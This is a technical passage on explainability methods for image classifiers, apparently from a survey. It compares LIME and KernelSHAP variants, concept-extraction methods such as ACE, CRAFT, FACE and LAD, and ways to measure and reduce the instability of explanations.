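*Inpainting Insights* introduces LILI, which uses a newer inpainter called LaMa. The paper uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure how natural the masked pictures look. FID compares the averages and covariances of a network's inner activations for two sets of pictures, and a lower number means the sets are more alike. Comparing 10,000 photographs with 50,000 masked versions gave an FID of 6.7 for LILI, 30.5 for LIME's mean-colour pictures and 56.5 for LIME-G, which uses DeepFill. By this measure, DeepFill's generated backgrounds were less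 natural than flat patches of colour.

A low FID doesn't prove that the inpainter removed anything, because an inpainter that perfectly restored every hidden object would get a nearly perfect FID. LaMa sometimes does restore them. In one picture, the program hides a region with three rose hips, but Quickshift has left slivers of the fruit just outside the boundary. LaMa uses these slivers to paint the rose hips back in, so the classifier's score barely changes and LIME assigns the rose hips almost no importance.

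LaMa worked as intended, since rose hips are the most plausible thing to find between slivers of rose hip. But the analyst wanted to know what the classifier does without them, and LaMa fills the gap with whatever probably belongs there. The researchers therefore enlarge each mask by a few pixels to cover the remnants. In their examples, an extra 8 pixels made the object disappear and the classifier's confidence drop. The larger masks also cut into neighbouring regions, so hiding one region removes part of another that is supposed to be visible. And they don't help if the rest of the picture indicates what is missing, as a car body does for a missing wheel.

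With LILI, LIME did rank the band-aid first. For a broader test, the researchers explained predictions for 100 ImageNet photographs and cropped each to the smallest rectangle that contained its most important regions. A crop with area a, as a share of the picture, and class probability p gets the score

ln(max(a, 0.05)) − ln(p)

so small crops that the network still recognizes get low scores, which are better. The researchers kept the best result over a range of cut-offs for each photograph.

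| Method | Mask enlargement | Average crop score | FID of masked pictures | Agreement between runs (Kendall's W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | none | −1.63 | 30.5 | 0.889 |
| LIME-G | 8 pixels | −1.74 | 56.5 | 0.723 |
| LILI | 3 pixels | −1.82 | 6.7 | 0.852 |

For LIME-G and LILI, the table shows the enlargement with the best crop score, but the researchers measured agreement between runs at an enlargement of 5 pixels. LILI's 0.19 advantage over LIME corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability, which is modest given that the middle half of LILI's scores spanned more than a full point. Enlarging LILI's masks by 8 pixels gave a worse average score than not enlarging them, so the setting that removes one object cleanly is not the best for every picture. Compact, recognizable crops also score better, but they may not show what the classifier used in the full photograph.

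LILI's rankings were slightly less consistent from run to run than LIME's. Mean-colour fill makes a hidden region look the same every time, but an inpainter fills it differently depending on which other regions are hidden, so the region's effect varies more between masked pictures. LILI also took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4 for LIME.

Another approach lets the user specify what should replace the object. According to *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021), a satisfactory explanation must show why the classifier chose one class rather than a particular alternative, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP compare the image only with uninformative patches. In the paper's method, the user picks a contrasting class, a generative model produces a matching image of that class, and the differences between the two images guide how the regions are drawn.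 If the generated bird had the same wing shape but different plumage, the comparison could separate wing pattern from wing shape.

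## From region scores to a set of concepts

Analysts usually keep the k regions that LIME or KernelSHAP scores highest and treat them as the concepts behind the prediction. But each score is one region's average contribution and doesn't reflect which other regions were selected.

### When the top regions duplicate each other

Suppose a photograph shows a car with two wheels and a number plate. The "car" score rises by 0.60 if at least one wheel is visible, and the number plate adds 0.20 by itself. KernelSHAP gives each wheel 0.30 and the plate 0.20, so the top two regions are the wheels. The wheels alone produce a score of 0.60, because the second adds nothing once the first is visible, whereas one wheel and the plate would produce 0.80.

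However, the two wheels are the better pair to remove, because hiding both lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.20, while hiding one wheel and the plate lowers it only to 0.60. The best pair therefore depends on whether the goal is to preserve the prediction by keeping those regions or to lower the score by removing them.

The conflict is reversed when regions work only in combination. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that can be treated as an image with five regions. Regions 1, 2 and 3 add 2 to the score when all three are visible, and regions 4 and 5 add 1 when both are. The Shapley values are 0.67 for each of the first three regions and 0.50 for each of the other two, so the top three include neither region 4 nor region 5. Czarnecki and colleagues consider this unfair, and their method selects regions 1, 2 and 4. Hiding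 those regions lowers the score from 3 to 0, whereas hiding the top three lowers it to 1. However, regions 1, 2 and 4 score 0 when shown alone, while the top three score 2.

### Choosing ten regions out of 250

They designed this method, the indivisible Shapley value, to divide things that come in whole units, such as seats in a parliament. For an image, the units are the k places in the explanation. The exact method requires the score of every coalition, so they use an approximation for images. It selects the region with the highest Shapley value, lowers the values of the remaining regions and repeats until it has k regions. In their experiments, they divided half of each reduction equally among the remaining regions and the other half in proportion to each region's synergy with the one just selected.

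The synergy of regions i and j is

synergy(i, j) = sum of Δ(S) / |S|² over every coalition S that contains both

where Δ(S) is the surplus of S, meaning its score minus the surpluses of all the smaller coalitions inside it. If the blank picture scores 0, the surplus of a pair is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}). Two parts that add 0.60 only when both are visible have a surplus of 0.60 and, if nothing else interacts with them, a synergy of 0.15. For the two wheels, the surplus is 0.60 − 0.60 − 0.60 = −0.60 and the synergy is −0.15.

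Synergy measures how much regions gain from appearing together, and exact duplicates score below zero. A set with low synergy avoids regions that depend on each other, but it can still contain many duplicates. The selection rule can even favour duplicates. If a chosen region's synergies with the others have a positive sum, the synergy-based part of the reduction becomes an increase for any region whose synergy with it is negative.

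Czarnecki and colleagues tested the approximation on 100 ImageNet pictures with an EfficientNet-B0 classifier. They cut each picture into about 250 SLIC superpixels, filled hidden regions with the average of 50 random pictures and selected ten regions. Compared with the ten regions with the highest Shapley values, the selected regions had 26.7% less total Shapley value and 89.3% less total synergy. In a photograph of a brown bear, seven of the ten highest-scoring regions were on the bear's shoulders, while the regions selected by the new method were more spread out.

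The silhouette score supports the claim of greater variety better than the drop in synergy does. This score, which is higher when points form tight clusters, fell from 0.583 to 0.505 for the positions of the selected regions, which shows that they were spread more widely over the picture. Two distant regions can still duplicate each other, though, as the wheels do. The researchers did not report deletion or insertion tests, so it is unknown whether the more varied sets are better at sustaining predictions when inserted or destroying them when deleted.

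An analyst who knows what the set is for can also build it by running the classifier. If the set is meant to sustain a prediction, the analyst can start from a blank picture and repeatedly reveal the region that raises the score most, given those already visible. Choosing 10 regions out of 250 this way takes 2,455 runs. This method would pick one wheel and then the plate, but if the regions matter only in combination, there is no basis for choosing the first one.

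### Averaging scores or counting ranks

To describe the whole model, the analyst has to combine explanations of many images. This is simplest when every image has the same named parts, as with faces. The table gives invented importance values for three face images, followed by two ways to combine them. Borda counting, a voting rule, gives a part 3 points for ranking first in an image, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last.

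| Part | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 7 |
| Nose | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Mouth | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 |

Averaging ranks the background first, although the background had no effect on the predictions for two of the three images. Borda counting ranks the eyes first and the background tied for last, although it almost entirely determined the prediction for the other image.

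The average doesn't show how many images a result comes from. One image with large values can outweigh many with small ones, which is a particular problem when scores vary in scale from image to image. Borda counting discards the size of the values. In image 3, the background would still get 3 points if its value were 0.06, and the nose's lead of 0.02 over the eyes counts as much as the background's lead of 0.85 over the nose.

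A compromise is to divide each image's values by their total before averaging, so that every image has equal weight. The eyes then rank first with 0.34 and the background second with 0.30. All three rules still use one number for both how often a part matters and how much it matters when it does. A single ranking therefore does not show that the background has a value of 0.90 in one image out of three, which is the important finding for someone looking for shortcuts. Doh and colleagues use Borda counting in their face-verification study.

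### Grouping regions across images

Superpixels have no counterparts in other images, so a program must match them before either rule applies. ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, does this by clustering. It cuts 50 images of a class into superpixels at three resolutions (15, 50 and 80 per image) to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each superpixel to the network's input size, records the activations it produces at a late layer and groups superpixels with similar activations. Each cluster is a candidate concept, and ACE ranks these candidates by TCAV score.

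ACE discards segments that fit poorly into their cluster. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of grass that appears in only one picture of a police van. Discarding such segments makes the clusters more consistent, but it can remove a cue, such as the background in the third face image, that decides a few predictions.

The clusters made sense to people. In a test, 30 participants spotted the odd one out among six image segments 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

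The concepts also affected the predictions of the network, Inception-V3. On 1,000 images from 100 classes, the network kept roughly 80% of its original accuracy when it saw only the top five concepts, and removing them made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. The researchers also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the classes, the network recognized more than 80% of these collages, so the arrangement of the parts apparently mattered little there, which a list of important parts would not have revealed.

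A TCAV score applies to a whole class, so ACE gives "steering wheel" the same importance in every car picture, including those that show no steering wheel. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* and propose CONE-SHAP, which keeps ACE's clustering but scores each region within its own image. To score a region, CONE-SHAP averages only over coalitions of its neighbours, which are the regions that touch it or belong to the same cluster. It samples five neighbours, hides different combinations of them and measures how much the class logit falls when the region is hidden too, while the rest of the image stays visible.

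Including regions from the same cluster helps with duplicates. A car's two wheels do not touch, but if both are in the "wheel" cluster, the program can hide them together and detect that they matter. However, if either a wheel or a number plate is enough for the classifier to recognize the car, and the two are far apart, the program never hides both, so each gets a value of zero.

The importance of a concept for the class is the average value of its regions:

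importance of a concept = (sum of its regions' values) / (number of its regions)

For a single image, CONE-SHAP adds the values instead of averaging them. If a wheel consists of four regions worth 0.1 each, its importance is 0.4 in that image, but it contributes an average of only 0.1 to the class ranking. The class average includes only images that contain the concept, so a rare concept with large effects can rank first.

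Li and colleagues tested the rankings on 20 random ImageNet classes, again with Inception-V3. They measured the model's accuracy after removing the top-ranked concepts and after showing only those concepts.

| Scoring rule | Top concept removed | Top five removed | Only top concept shown | Only top five shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, as in ACE | 61.0 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 48.6 |
| Hiding one region at a time | 34.6 | 8.4 | 44.4 | 61.4 |
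| Sampled Shapley values | 34.5 | 5.9 | 44.6 | 63.4 |
| CONE-SHAP | 34.2 | 4.7 | 46.6 | 67.8 |

Most of the improvement over ACE comes from hiding regions. The simplest rule that does this ignores combinations but still scores far higher than TCAV, and the neighbourhood calculation adds a few more points. The test favours these rules because it also hides regions, whereas TCAV measures the effect of a small change in the activations.

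### How much of the model a concept set covers

A ranking does not show whether the listed concepts are enough to explain the model. Ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still leave out most of what the network uses. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) measures this with a completeness score. Each concept is a direction in activation space, and the score is based on how well the network classifies images when given only their positions along those directions.

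For each part of an image, the program measures how far the activations extend along each direction and sets small values to zero. A small trained network translates these numbers back into activations, and the remaining layers of the classifier make a prediction from them. The completeness of a concept set S is

η(S) = (accuracy using only S − a) / (accuracy of the full classifier − a)

where a is the accuracy of random guessing, and the small network should be the best one available for the task. Suppose there are 50 classes, so that a is 0.02, and the full classifier has an accuracy of 0.90. If the concepts alone give 0.81, their completeness is 0.79/0.88, or about 0.90.

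ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness among the concepts. It uses the Shapley formula with concepts in place of regions and η in place of the image score, so the values add up to the completeness of the full set.

Because completeness, η, measures accuracy over many images, ConceptSHAP can find dependencies that region scores miss. If a classifier responds when exactly one of two regions is visible, LIME and KernelSHAP give both regions zero. Yeh and colleagues discuss the same case for two concepts, each present independently in half the images. One concept alone predicts the answer no better than guessing, but both together determine it, so η is 0 for either concept and 1 for the pair. ConceptSHAP therefore gives each concept 0.5.

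However, completeness measures how well the concepts predict the label, which can differ from how much the classifier uses them. As with the conditional value function, a "bonnet" direction can be credited with the wheel's contribution, because the small network can infer the wheel from the bonnet. Completeness also compares predictions with the true labels, so a set of concepts can be fully complete without reproducing the classifier's particular mistakes.

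Duplicates distort this ranking too. If a concept contributes 0.40 and the set includes an exact copy, each gets 0.20, and both may fall below a concept worth 0.30. Yeh and colleagues extracted 70 directions using photographs of 50 kinds of animal, then dropped one of every pair that pointed almost the same way, which left 53. One of the remaining concepts, grass, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

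They also tested their extraction method on artificial pictures with up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the labels. People who looked at the image patches closest to each extracted direction identified all five. They identified three using ACE's concepts, and just under four using either principal component analysis or k-means clustering, two standard statistical methods. This is stronger evidence than a test on photographs because the right answer was known, though the pictures were much simpler than photographs.

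### Splitting activations into parts

CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues, finds its directions by factorising the activations. It cuts random crops from images that the network assigned to one class, whether correctly or not, and stores their activations in a table A with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, whose product is close to A:

A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a direction, interpreted as a concept, and U records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. Neither matrix has negative entries, so every crop is a sum of concepts that cannot cancel each other. Rectangular crops don't need the fill that ACE adds around its irregular segments. If a concept is hard to interpret, the user can split it into simpler ones by repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer on the crops that show it most strongly.

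To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies the strength of each by a random number between 0 and 1 and records how the class score y varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[ Var(y | all random numbers except concept i's) ] / Var(y)

The total Sobol index of concept i is the average variance in the score when only that concept can change, as a share of the score's overall variance. It includes interactions with other concepts. If the score is the sum of two equally strong concepts, each has an index of 0.50. If the score is their product, each has an index of 0.57, and the two add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. The index has no sign, so a concept that counts strongly against the class can rank first.

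The choice of scoring rule matters less when the concepts come from a layer near the output. If only one linear layer remains, the logit is a weighted sum of the concept strengths. When concepts are then switched on and off in one image, LIME and Shapley values agree on each concept's score, and the Sobol index is proportional to the square of that score. At earlier layers, interactions between concepts can make the rules disagree, as they do for image regions.

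On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the logit faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores, and adding them in that order raised it faster. Fel and colleagues also ran Colin and colleagues' prediction test and divided the accuracy of people who had seen explanations by that of people who had not. On the husky-and-wolf task, the ratio was 1.53 for CRAFT, 1.34 for the best heatmap method and 1.15 for ACE. On the leaf task, it was 1.15 for CRAFT and 1.13 for the best heatmap method. On the task with two foxes, CRAFT's ratio was 0.87, so its explanations did not help there.

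A factorisation can reproduce the activations closely and still change the classifier's prediction, because the output is much more sensitive to small errors in some directions than in others. *FACE* (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction) tested this on images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, replacing their activations with CRAFT's reconstruction and running the final layer again. For the class "train", only 40% of the predictions were still correct.

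FACE therefore adds a second term to the quantity that the factorisation minimizes:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL( p ‖ q )

Here p contains the class probabilities computed from the original activations, and q contains those computed from the reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over the classes, which is 0 when p and q are equal. The weight λ sets how much errors in the predictions count relative to errors in the activations.

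The comparison covered ten ImageNet classes, five classes from COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and four face attributes. The deletion test measured accuracy as concepts were removed in order of importance, and the insertion test measured it as they were restored. Both were scored so that higher is better. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, FACE scored 0.891 on deletion and 0.969 on insertion, compared with 0.752 and 0.932 for CRAFT. On faces, the deletion scores were much closer, at 0.635 for FACE and 0.604 for CRAFT.

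To get this improvement, λ has to be tuned to the dataset. On ImageNet and COCO, a λ of 10⁻⁵ worked well and values of 1,000 or more sharply reduced the scores, while on faces the results kept improving up to about 10⁵. FACE works only with convolutional networks, and nobody has yet tested whether people find its concepts understandable. For the attribute "gray hair", CRAFT highlighted hair and FACE highlighted facial features. The researchers conclude that the classifier relies on the face, but they base this on FACE's own analysis, and later benchmark results raise doubts about how faithful such extracted concepts are.

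### How many concepts, and what to call them

CRAFT and FACE require the user to choose the number of concepts. If the number is too high, several concepts may show nearly the same thing. Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), introduced in 2026 by Bianchi, Campi and colleagues in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, sets this number automatically. It also replaces CRAFT's random crops with crops around the areas where the network's activations are strongest, typically three to eight per picture.

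ABC factorises the activations of these crops repeatedly, each time with a different number of concepts (from 7 to 20 in the experiments), and keeps the factorisation in which each concept's 50 best examples are most alike. It then discards concepts whose examples have an average similarity below 0.5 and can merge any two whose directions have a similarity above 0.85. For one network's "volcano" class, this removed one incoherent concept and merged two that both showed clouds and smoke. Between 4 and 12 concepts remained per class.

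To test whether people could tell the concepts apart, the researchers showed 216 participants an example crop and asked which of three groups of pictures showed the same concept. Participants scored an average of 94.9% for ABC and 69.3% for CRAFT. The merging probably explains part of this gap, because CRAFT ran with its default of ten concepts, some of which overlapped, and the question is hard to answer when two groups look similar. When the researchers removed concepts from 5,000 images and measured the class logit, the two methods performed about equally, except that removing ABC's first concept caused a larger drop.

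Merging similar directions removes only one kind of redundancy. A wheel and a number plate have different activations, so ABC would keep both even if either is enough for the prediction. Bianchi and colleagues compute ABC's class-level rankings as plain averages over 100 images, which can hide unusual cases. They show one such case separately, a photograph of a volcano that a network labelled "traffic light". The most important concept was traffic lights hanging from cables, and it matched power lines in the picture.

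In all these methods, a person still has to look at the examples and decide what each concept is. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, July 2026) attaches the names before the factorisation. Its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), uses a language model to generate 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" or "green eyes" for a cat. LAD then draws a small red circle at each point of a 7 × 7 grid on the image, and CLIP rates how well each phrase fits the circled spot.

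These ratings form a fixed table S, which takes the place of U:

A ≈ SWᵀ

LAD only has to find W, the direction in the classifier's activations that corresponds to each phrase. For a new image, it keeps W fixed and calculates from the activations how strongly each named concept is present, so it no longer needs CLIP.

Akash and colleagues compared LAD with FACE and CRAFT on 500 ImageNet classes, 364 scene classes from Places365, and retinal photographs covering four diseases. As in *FACE*, higher scores are better.

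| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Insertion, Places365 | Deletion, Places365 | Deletion, retina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 | 0.954 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.850 |

On the retina photographs, all three methods scored 0.980 for insertion. FACE remains ahead on deletion for ordinary photographs. The researchers attribute this to the fact that FACE can use any direction that affects the prediction, including directions that have no name. LAD's deletion score on ImageNet rose to 0.953 with 50 phrases instead of 25.

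When they also replaced the fixed ratings with learned ones, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the language guides the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. It evidently does so within LAD, but it is not essential for finding such directions, since CRAFT reaches 0.808 without any language.

The scores do not measure whether the names are right, since shuffling the 25 phrases among the finished directions would leave every number in the table unchanged. The examples provide some evidence for the names. "Maple neck" marks the neck of the guitar in picture after picture, while FACE's leading concept marks different parts. The percentage that LAD prints beside each name is the concept's share in reconstructing the activations, not its effect on the class score.

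LAD can find only concepts that the language model suggested. A list for "invoice" might include "company logo" and "table of prices" but not the printed identification codes that document classifiers use as shortcuts. The factorisation is still fitted to the activations that such a code causes, so it may assign them to whichever phrases CLIP rated highly at the same spot. The shortcut would then appear under another concept's name.

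## Why the same method can give different concepts

A concept set can change even when the classifier, the photograph and the regions stay the same. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran LIME three times on a photograph that an Inception V3 network had labelled "Bernese mountain dog". Each run used 100 masked images, and the three explanations differed noticeably in which regions counted for and against the label. Each run took about 20 seconds on their hardware, and the time grew in proportion to the number of masked images, so an application that has to answer quickly may not have time for many more.

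### Four kinds of instability

LIME's coefficients for the dog photograph vary with the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. Each new seed gives LIME a new batch of masked images. The coefficients scatter around fixed values, and the scatter shrinks as the batch grows.

As the batch grows, the coefficients approach different values for each bandwidth, segmentation or fill, so a larger batch does not remove the instability between settings. In the four-region bicycle example where the classifier needs all three parts, the cycle path ranks last at LIME's default bandwidth and first at a very large one, even with no sampling error.

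Explanations can also differ between near-identical images, such as a photograph and a recompressed copy. Slight pixel changes can move the superpixel boundaries, so the program scores different regions. They can also change how the classifier processes the image, in which case the explanation should change. An unchanged prediction is weak evidence that the classifier is still processing the input in the same way. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) rounded people's ages to a few values before passing them to an income classifier. Depending on the rounding, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same predicted class while their KernelSHAP value for age changed by more than it did in 95% of comparisons between reruns.

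Finally, a global ranking depends on which images are sampled. Suppose one concept appears in 2% of a class's images, with an importance of 0.90 each time, and another appears in every image, with an importance of 0.025. Over the whole class, their average importances are 0.018 and 0.025, so the common concept ranks higher. A random sample of 50 images, the number ACE uses, misses the rare concept 36% of the time. The sample contains it at least twice 26% of the time, and then the rare concept ranks higher. Only sampling more images reduces this variation, because running LIME for longer on each image doesn't change which images are in the sample.

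### Measuring agreement between runs

The Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between two top-k lists, ignores the order within the lists and the sizes of the values. If the sixth region's value rises to 0.001 above the fifth's, the index for the top five falls from 1 to 0.67, just as it would if the most important region had dropped out of the list.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings:

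ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (M(M² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between region i's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Its weakness is that unimportant regions count as much as important ones. Suppose five of 60 regions matter and keep their places in both runs, while the other 55 have values near zero and come out in random order. The correlation is then only about 0.23, although the top five are identical. If the rankings differ only in that the first two regions swap places, it is 0.9999.

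Kendall's W extends the comparison to any number of runs, with 1 for complete agreement. With m runs, it corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of

(mW − 1) / (m − 1)

A W of 0.85, about the value for LILI, therefore means an average correlation of 0.70 if there were two runs and 0.83 if there were ten. Zhao and colleagues point out that W also can't distinguish between two explanations that rank the regions the same way but give them different values. They add a measure of how much each region's rank varies across runs, weighted by the region's importance, so that rank changes among unimportant regions have little effect.

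### How often two regions swap places

Suppose two regions have true values of 0.20 and 0.18, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.02. The difference between the estimates has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02, or 0.028. It falls below zero in about 24% of runs, which puts the regions in the wrong order. Two runs give different orders about 36% of the time.

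To bring the 24% down to 5%, the true difference has to be 1.645 standard errors instead of 0.707. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of masked images, so this takes (1.645/0.707)², or about 5.4, times as many masked images.

If the surrogate is typically off by r = 0.1, the rough formula for LIME's random error, 2r/√n, gives a standard error of 0.02 for 100 masked images. For two regions 0.02 apart, about 540 images would then bring the swap rate to 5%, and LIME's default of 1,000 would bring it to about 1%. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so two regions 0.001 apart would need about 216,000 images to reach 5%.

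That formula underestimates the error for small batches because it ignores how many coefficients the regression estimates. With M regions, the error is closer to 2r/√(n − M). For 60 regions and 100 images, this gives 0.032 instead of 0.02, and the two regions swap in 33% of runs. With fewer images than coefficients, a regression without a penalty has no unique solution.

### When the masked images all score alike

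A large batch of masked images is of little use if they all get nearly the same score. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, show this with a photograph of a hyena that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with 99.46% probability. They cut it into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and ran LIME with 1,000 masked images. With 50 superpixels, the scores varied enough for the regression to pick out certain regions, but with more superpixels, the scores bunched together and the coefficients became small and nearly equal.

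The number of regions matters because LIME hides each region with probability one half. The visible share of the regions has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points with 50 regions and 3.5 with 200, so with many regions almost every masked image is close to half hidden. If the network no longer recognizes a half-hidden hyena, its scores for nearly all the masked images are close to zero.

The shape detector from the discussion of LIME shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose that ten of 60 regions must all be visible for a score of 1, and the score is otherwise 0. Only one masked image in 1,024 meets this condition. In 38% of runs with 1,000 masked images, none does, so every score is 0 and the scores can't distinguish the ten regions from the others. In another 37%, exactly one does. The regression then gives weight to every region visible in that image, including both the ten relevant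 regions and about 25 irrelevant ones. Chance mostly determines the top five, and a new seed will produce a different five.

Scores can also bunch together near the top. For a photograph of an indigo bunting, Rashid and colleagues found that black fill spread the scores over the whole range, while LIME's default mean-colour fill left most of them high, presumably because the bird's colours survived well enough for the network to recognize it. The choice of fill therefore affects both how reproducible a ranking is and what it means.

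### Remedies for LIME

The simplest remedy is to use more masked images until the ranking settles. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a hypothesis test based on the central limit theorem to decide how many are needed. A run with clear gaps between its regions' scores can stop early, but near-ties need many more images, as the figure of 216,000 shows.

BayLIME, the method of Zhao and colleagues, adds prior knowledge. In the simplest case, with one region, its result is a weighted average:

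(λ · prior value + a · LIME's estimate) / (λ + a)

Here λ expresses confidence in the prior value, and a grows with the number of masked images. When λ equals a, the prior halves the scatter between runs, which would otherwise take four times as many images. But if the prior value is wrong by 0.10, it adds the same error of 0.05 to every run, so comparing runs does not reveal it. The prior values can come from explanations of similar images, tests of the model, or another explanation method. If they come from a Grad-CAM heatmap, agreement between BayLIME and Grad-CAM is no longer independent evidence for either.

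Zhao and colleagues also want explanations to be less sensitive to the bandwidth. They measure this by picking random pairs of bandwidths, dividing the change in importance values by the change in bandwidth for each pair, and taking the median. A prior does not depend on the bandwidth, so a strong prior improves this measure even if the prior is wrong.

Tan and colleagues change how LIME samples its masked images. They show two LIME runs on the same photograph whose selected regions had a Jaccard index below 0.4, even though each run used 16,384 masked images. If both runs listed the same number of regions, they shared fewer than 57% of them. With the package's default weights, that many images should give standard errors of only about 0.002. In the paper's formula, however, each additional hidden region divides an image's weight by about nine million. The few images with the fewest hidden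 regions therefore determine the whole fit, and those images change with the random seed.

GLIME-Binomial draws masked images in proportion to LIME's weights and then counts them all equally. It converges to the same values as the weighted version, but much faster. The bandwidth still has to suit the method. At a bandwidth of 0.25, the formula hides each region with a probability of about one in nine million. With 20 regions and 16,384 images, 96% of runs would then contain only copies of the intact photograph, so they would agree perfectly without showing which regions matter. At a bandwidth of 1, each region is hidden 27% of the time, so the regression can compare images with and without it.

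Rashid and colleagues also change the sampling, to obtain more varied scores. For each masked image, their program picks a random number q between 0 and 1 and shows each region with probability q. Every number of visible regions, from none to all M, is then equally likely. To compensate, they multiply the weight of an image with i visible regions by

(M + 1) · C(M, i) / 2ᴹ

which restores the importance that ordinary LIME would give to images of that kind. They tested this stratified sampling on 150 ImageNet photographs, with 50 to 200 superpixels, 1,000 masked images per run and ten runs per setting. The scores covered much more of the range between zero and the original score. The coefficients varied more from region to region, and on average the surrogate fitted better. For the hyena, the highlighted spot stayed roughly the same as the number of superpixels changed.

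These results do not show that the rankings are more stable, because the study did not compare rankings from different seeds. Noise also makes coefficients vary more. With 200 regions, the correction factor gives most images so little weight that 1,000 images carry about as much information as 125 equally weighted ones, fewer than the number of coefficients. This could increase both the variation in the coefficients and the apparent fit. With unlimited images, the method would return the same nearly equal coefficients as LIME, because the correction restores LIME's own weights.

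*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) replaces random sampling with a designed experiment, choosing inputs to estimate the coefficients as precisely as possible. The method was developed for tabular data, where it significantly reduced the number of model runs. The same idea would work with masks. A standard design with 64 masked images can show each of 60 regions in exactly half of the images and each pair of regions together in exactly a quarter. By the formulas above, with r = 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.025, compared with roughly 0.1 for 64 random images.

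A fixed design gives the same ranking every time, and so does ordinary LIME with a fixed seed. In both cases the error remains, but the analyst can no longer see it by rerunning the program.

Other LIME variants are for particular kinds of data. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) covers SLICE, which is meant to make explanations of image classifiers more consistent, and two variants for signals such as heart recordings.

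### Standard errors for KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP's estimates also vary between runs, unless the program can score every coalition. Covert and Lee found in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the estimates are almost unbiased even with modest samples, so nearly all of the error is random. They conjectured that this error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved the conjecture in *Shapley Values* and gave a formula for the standard errors. In a test on an artificial function of four features, the formula closely matched the variation over 1,000 repetitions, even with samples of 256 coalitions.

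An analyst with standard errors can estimate the risk of a swap from a single run. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) calculates them by repeatedly resampling the coalitions already scored. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) processes coalitions in small batches and stops once the largest standard error is below a set share of the range between the highest and lowest values, for example 2.5%. If the values span 0.20, that threshold is 0.005. With standard errors of that size, regions 0.02 apart very rarely swap, but regions 0.005 apart still swap 24% of the time.

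Part of the error comes from drawing the same coalitions repeatedly. With 60 regions, KernelSHAP's weights put 22% of all draws on pictures with exactly one region visible or exactly one hidden. Only 120 such pictures exist, so about 520 of 2,400 draws would fall on them. The SHAP package avoids some of this repetition by including all coalitions of a given size once a sample would be expected to cover them. Aanes avoids it by sampling without replacement.

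*shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes another correction. The original method weights each coalition by how often it was drawn, which adds noise. The corrected weight depends only on the coalition's probability of being drawn. In the experiments the paper cites, this correction together with paired sampling matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% as many coalitions.

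Leverage SHAP instead changes the sampling probabilities. It draws coalitions according to their leverage, a measure of how strongly one observation can influence a regression. In KernelSHAP's regression, this makes every coalition size equally likely, so only about 80 of the 2,400 draws would fall on the 120 nearly blank or nearly complete pictures.

### Why it helps to sample in pairs

Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, in which the program scores the complement Sᶜ of every coalition S that it draws. If S shows the wheel and hides everything else, Sᶜ hides the wheel and shows everything else. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this works so well. Any value function v is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

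v_odd(S) = (v(S) − v(Sᶜ)) / 2

v_even(S) = (v(S) + v(Sᶜ)) / 2

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. To see this, take any order of revealing the regions, and the same order reversed. If region i joins S in the first, it joins the complement of S ∪ {i} in the second. Its two contributions add up to

[ v(S ∪ {i}) − v((S ∪ {i})ᶜ) ] − [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ]

If v is even, both brackets are zero, so the contributions cancel. Every order has a reverse, so the average over all orders is zero as well.

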